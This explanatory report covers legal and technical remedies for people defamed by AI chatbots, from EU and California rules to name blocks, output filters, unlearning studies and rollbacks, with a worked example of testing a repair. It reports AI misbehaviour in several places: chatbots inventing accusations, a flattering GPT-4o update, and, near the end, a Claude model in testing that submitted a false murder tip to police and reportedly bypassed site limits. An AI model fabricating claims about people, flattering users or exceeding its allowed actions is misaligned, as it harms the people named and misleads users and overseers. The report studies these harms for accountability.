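Under the DSA, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. A notice gives it that knowledge if a careful reader could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Tarrow should therefore attach her certificate, so the platform doesn't have to investigate whether she has a conviction. If the platform then leaves the post up, it may lose its protection from liability.

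This system fits a screenshot on X much better than the original conversation, because the chatbot wrote the accusation itself and the company was not simply storing something for a user. The Munich court used similar reasoning when it refused to let Google rely on the DSA's protection for hosts. The company may therefore lose that protection without having to offer Tarrow an Article 16 form.

Very large platforms must also assess the risks that their services create. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this properly before introducing Grok's features. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but such investigations don't decide individual complaints.

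### What the EU AI Act offers one person

The AI Act contains three provisions that might help a subject. Under Article 85, anyone with reason to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market-surveillance authority. The article started to apply on 2 August 2026. The authority has to take the complaint into account but has no deadline for answering it. Tarrow would have difficulty finding a rule that the chatbot company had broken, because the Act has no general requirement that chatbots tell the truth about people. The Munich court noted that this right to complain does not replace other legal remedies.

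Article 86 is more useful to the man whose bank refused him a loan. It lets anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a "high-risk" AI system ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of its role and the main reasons for the decision. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the bank would have to explain its decision, but it would not have to show him how it had treated other applicants.

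Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities. One person's death or serious injury counts, as does a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination. The provider normally has 15 days to report from when it becomes aware of the incident, or 10 if someone has died, so a report from the person affected can start that period.

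These last two rights officially start on the same date as Article 85, but they depend on the rules that define high-risk systems. In May 2026 the Council of the EU and the European Parliament agreed to delay those rules until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The refused applicant will probably have to wait until December 2027 to rely on Article 86, but the GDPR already gives him some rights to information about automated decisions.

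General-purpose chatbots are not usually high-risk systems. But since August 2025, Article 55 has required the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". It is unclear whether one false accusation would count as a serious incident. A pattern of false accusations against one profession would make a stronger case.

### California's SB 53

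Some US states also require developers to report incidents, but these laws cover much larger dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, these developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public can also report incidents to the emergency office.

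A critical safety incident can involve harm to one person, such as an injury caused by developers losing control of a model. Other incidents must involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Falsely calling a court reporter an embezzler is far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours but is also aimed at catastrophes.

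### Who has to act, and when

| Type of report | Who must act | Deadline | What the subject must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about a private person, US | The developer, if a court finds it liable | None for correcting the claim | A false and damaging statement that someone else received, usually with negligence and injury |
| False claim about a public figure, US | The developer, if a court finds it liable | None for correcting the claim | The same, but with actual malice instead of negligence |
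| False claim in an AI search summary, Germany | The search company | Set by the court | That the summary identifies and harms them. The company must then show that damaging factual claims are true |
| Inaccurate personal data, EU | The company that controls the data | One month to answer, or three if the request is complex | Their identity and the correct information |
| Intimate image on a platform, US | The platform | 48 hours | A signed request with the image's location, a good-faith statement that they did not consent, and contact details |
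| Illegal content on a platform, EU | The hosting service | "Timely", with no fixed limit | The exact link, the reasons, their name and email address, and a good-faith statement |
| Decision based on a high-risk AI system, EU | Whoever used the system, such as a bank | No fixed limit, and probably no duty before December 2027 | That the decision relied on the system's output and significantly affected them |
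| Suspected breach of the AI Act | The market-surveillance authority | None | Grounds for believing that someone broke the Act |
| Serious incident with a high-risk system, EU | The provider | 15 days, or ten after a death, probably from December 2027 | Nothing, though their report can make the provider aware of the incident |
| Critical safety incident, California | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing, but most harms to one person don't qualify |

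## How developers repair a reported fault and how the repair can be checked

Ines Tarrow's complaint reaches the chatbot company with her certificate, the neighbour's shared conversation and the counts from the consumer group's test runs. How far it gets depends partly on the channel it comes through.

Most chatbots have a feedback button under each answer. Only the person in the conversation can press it, so the neighbour could have used it but Tarrow could not. The company may use the ratings as statistics or training data but does not have to reply to them.

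Developers must reply to privacy requests, even from people without an account. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI publish a contact for such requests. But non-users may struggle to supply the evidence requested. A form OpenAI introduced in 2023 asked for the prompts that produced the output, and a subject who heard about the output second-hand may not have them.

### What happens inside the company

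Companies rarely describe how they decide which reports to act on. One of the few accounts is *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2023). They interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in looking for harmful behaviour in AI products. The study dates from when public chatbots were only months old. The interviewees also cared enough about the problem to volunteer, so a typical team may be less receptive.

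Five of these employees collected users' own words to persuade colleagues that a fault was worth fixing, and one found that users' bad experiences persuaded business managers far more than graphs did. But all 12 also needed figures to show their leadership. When one employee answered a request for a percentage with a complicated story, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". Tarrow's complaint should therefore include both her account of the harm and the result of three accusations in 20 runs.

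Counting votes can hide the reports that matter most in an audit, because a person who disagrees with everybody else may be the only one who can see the harm. In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company might throw out that person's answers.

Eight of the 12 said companies put some people's complaints ahead of others'. One employee said priority was all about users' "yelling power", and that the business team would have to favour a large group from a major research institute over a single user from a community college, even if both raised concerns about the same product.

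Half of them mentioned the risk of bad publicity. One had seen users look for the worst possible output and post it on social media instead of reporting it. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from computer security, where a researcher gives the company a fixed time to repair a fault and publishes the fault if the company doesn't repair it. This would suit Tarrow, who has her own reason to complain privately first, because every article about the accusation repeats it.

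### How often a recorded harm leads to a repair

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, all submitted before December 2024. They worked out ten kinds of response from a sample of 200 incidents, then had GPT-4 Turbo look for each kind in the whole collection:

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Statement by whoever was responsible | 51.0% |
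| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Start of legal action | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11.4% |
| Fine, criminal charge or other penalty | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
| Permanent end of a product or feature | 4.4% |

A statement could be an apology or a denial. Only a quarter of incidents led to any penalty, compensation or removal. The people affected had little influence beyond going to court, which users did in 84 incidents and non-users in 27. Payments could also be small. A Milan court, for example, ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation.

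Tarrow can't work out her chances from these figures. The repository covers incidents ranging from car crashes to facial recognition. Like other news-based collections, it omits complaints that never reached a journalist, many of which may have achieved nothing. It also omits repairs that companies made quietly. GPT-4 Turbo's coding matched that of human coders on 87% of the responses they checked, so the smaller percentages are especially rough.

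### Five kinds of repair

If the company decides to act, it can intervene at several points. A name block is a rule outside the model that stops any answer containing a given name. An output filter also works outside the model but looks for a particular claim, for example by checking for "Tarrow" near "embezzlement". Correcting a search source changes what the chatbot reads before it answers. Editing and unlearning change the model itself, and a rollback replaces it with an earlier version.

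| Repair | Reach | Likely speed | Side effects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name block | Every answer with that exact name, on the company's own service | Hours | Silences true statements and affects namesakes | A nickname or different spelling gets past it |
| Output filter | One claim about one person | Hours or days | May stop true sentences that use the same words | A paraphrase or translation gets past it |
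| Corrected source | Answers that use that source, possibly in several chatbots | Days or longer, if another site has to act | Few, if the correction is right | The model repeats the claim with search off or finds another bad source |
| Editing or unlearning | Every use of the changed model, including downloaded copies | Days or weeks | Can damage related knowledge | The claim returns under other questions or after further changes |
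| Rollback | Everyone using the new version | About a day, if the old version is still available | Also removes the update's improvements | The old version has the same fault |

A filter has to tell apart sentences that look very similar. A crude filter would block the true sentence "Tarrow covered the trial of a treasurer convicted of embezzlement" and let through the false sentence "Tarrow went to prison for stealing from her employer".

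Sometimes the source contains no error to correct. In Ashley MacIsaac's case, the articles about the other man with his surname may be accurate, and Google would then have to make its system distinguish between the two men.

### The block on "David Mayer"

In November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that including the name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, so someone who pasted in a guest list with a David Mayer on it would have lost the conversation.

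Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect. One is that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023. A Techdirt reader noticed the block on his name about a month after the threat, which suggests that the block was OpenAI's repair. But an article in the AI Incident Database reports that a journalist tested the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue, and found no such block.

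Many people suspected that ChatGPT blocked the name "David Mayer" because of the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild. He denied asking for the block, and ChatGPT would discuss him freely as "David de Rothschild", according to ZME Science. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it removed the block.

While the block lasted, it affected everyone called David Mayer. When one user entered the name as their own in ChatGPT's settings, ChatGPT refused to acknowledge it, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*. None of these people had complained, and the error message did not explain what was wrong.

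If ChatGPT had explained that it could not discuss Brian Hood because of a legal complaint, readers would have wondered what he was trying to hide. The unexplained error also drew attention, because it led people to search for blocked names and publish a list of them. A narrower repair that stops only the false claim avoids both problems.

### Whether unlearned facts come back

Unlearning usually means training a model further, with a penalty for producing the unwanted information, while trying to preserve the rest of what it has learned. This may remove the information or only make it harder to extract.

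Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They took models that had been through unlearning, retrained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, and then asked about others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts. Since the retraining did not include them, most must still have been in the models.

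Information can also return without anybody trying to recover it. Companies often round the numbers in a model to make it cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?*, tested how this affects unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after heavy rounding. These methods change each number only slightly to protect those other abilities, and rounding can cancel such small changes.

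Both studies used small open models, and newer methods may work better. The studies still give Tarrow a reason to test the version the public uses, because a repair that works on an engineer's copy may stop working after rounding.

If the model invented the accusation and has no stored fact to unlearn, the company would have to train it to answer correctly about Tarrow or to reply "I don't know."

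### The rollback of a flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT so flattering. Late on 27 April, after users had complained, it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update. The automated test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

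One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers they enjoy, so the ratings can favour flattery. Ratings are also a poor way to detect false accusations, since Tarrow's neighbour might well have given the answer a thumbs-up.

Mass complaints led to this rollback within days, but a rollback might not help Tarrow even if thousands of people complained on her behalf. If the previous version also links her name to embezzlement, restoring it would not fix the fault.

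### Checking Tarrow's repair

The company tells Tarrow that it has fixed the problem. To check such a claim, the consumer group had written ten new questions about her before sending the complaint, measured how often each produced the accusation, and kept them secret. It did the same with German and French translations of the original question. If the company had seen all of these, it could have patched the answers to those exact questions and left the fault in place.

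The group turns search off, as before, and gets these (invented) results:

| Question | Before | After the first repair | After the second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is Ines Tarrow?" | 3 of 20 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Ten secret wordings | 13 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| German and French versions | 14 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

If the group had only repeated the original question, it would have declared the first repair a success. The other rows suggest that the company had installed a filter for certain English phrases. The group sends back the totals but keeps the questions secret. The company then makes the chatbot search the web whenever someone asks about Tarrow, even if the user has turned search off. This works much better, but the chatbot still makes one accusation in 100 runs.

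The group also checks that the repair has not caused new problems. The chatbot should still describe Tarrow as a court reporter and still discuss another Ines Tarrow, a dentist. The group asks about the treasurer too, whose conviction was real, because a repair could clear Tarrow by making the chatbot falsely deny that conviction.

Seven weeks later, the company releases a new model. The group reruns every test and finds the accusation in nine of 100 German and French answers, because nobody had carried the search rule over to the new version. Software engineers run regression tests before every release to check that old faults have not returned. The company could add Tarrow's questions to its own tests, but it would then have to keep a list of people and the crimes its chatbot has falsely accused them of. It should restrict access to that list and let people refuse to be on it.

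Companies don't announce every change, so the group also repeats the tests once a month. Unlike the group, the company can search its logs of real conversations for the accusation. That would show whether the repair works for the questions people actually ask.

### When the developer finds the harm first

Sometimes the developer discovers a harm before the people affected do. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was being tested on inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on the form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

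The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 8 October, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) and the report in Fortune give the date of the notice as 7 October.

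The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so checking the test's records in July would have helped far more than faster notification.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and similar incidents. According to the report, the company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The report leaves out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations.

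Telling the police made sense because they held the false information and could have acted on it. But if the tip had named a suspect and got past the spam filter, an innocent person might have come under investigation with no way of knowing that an AI model was responsible. In that case, the developer should make sure the suspect finds out too.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose the company searches its logs and finds that 40 users have read the false claim about Tarrow. It should tell her, which is easy because her newspaper publishes her email address. For a private person with a common name, the company may have no safe way to do this, since a message to the wrong person would spread the accusation. It can still correct the claim for the users who read it by adding a note to the conversations where it appeared.
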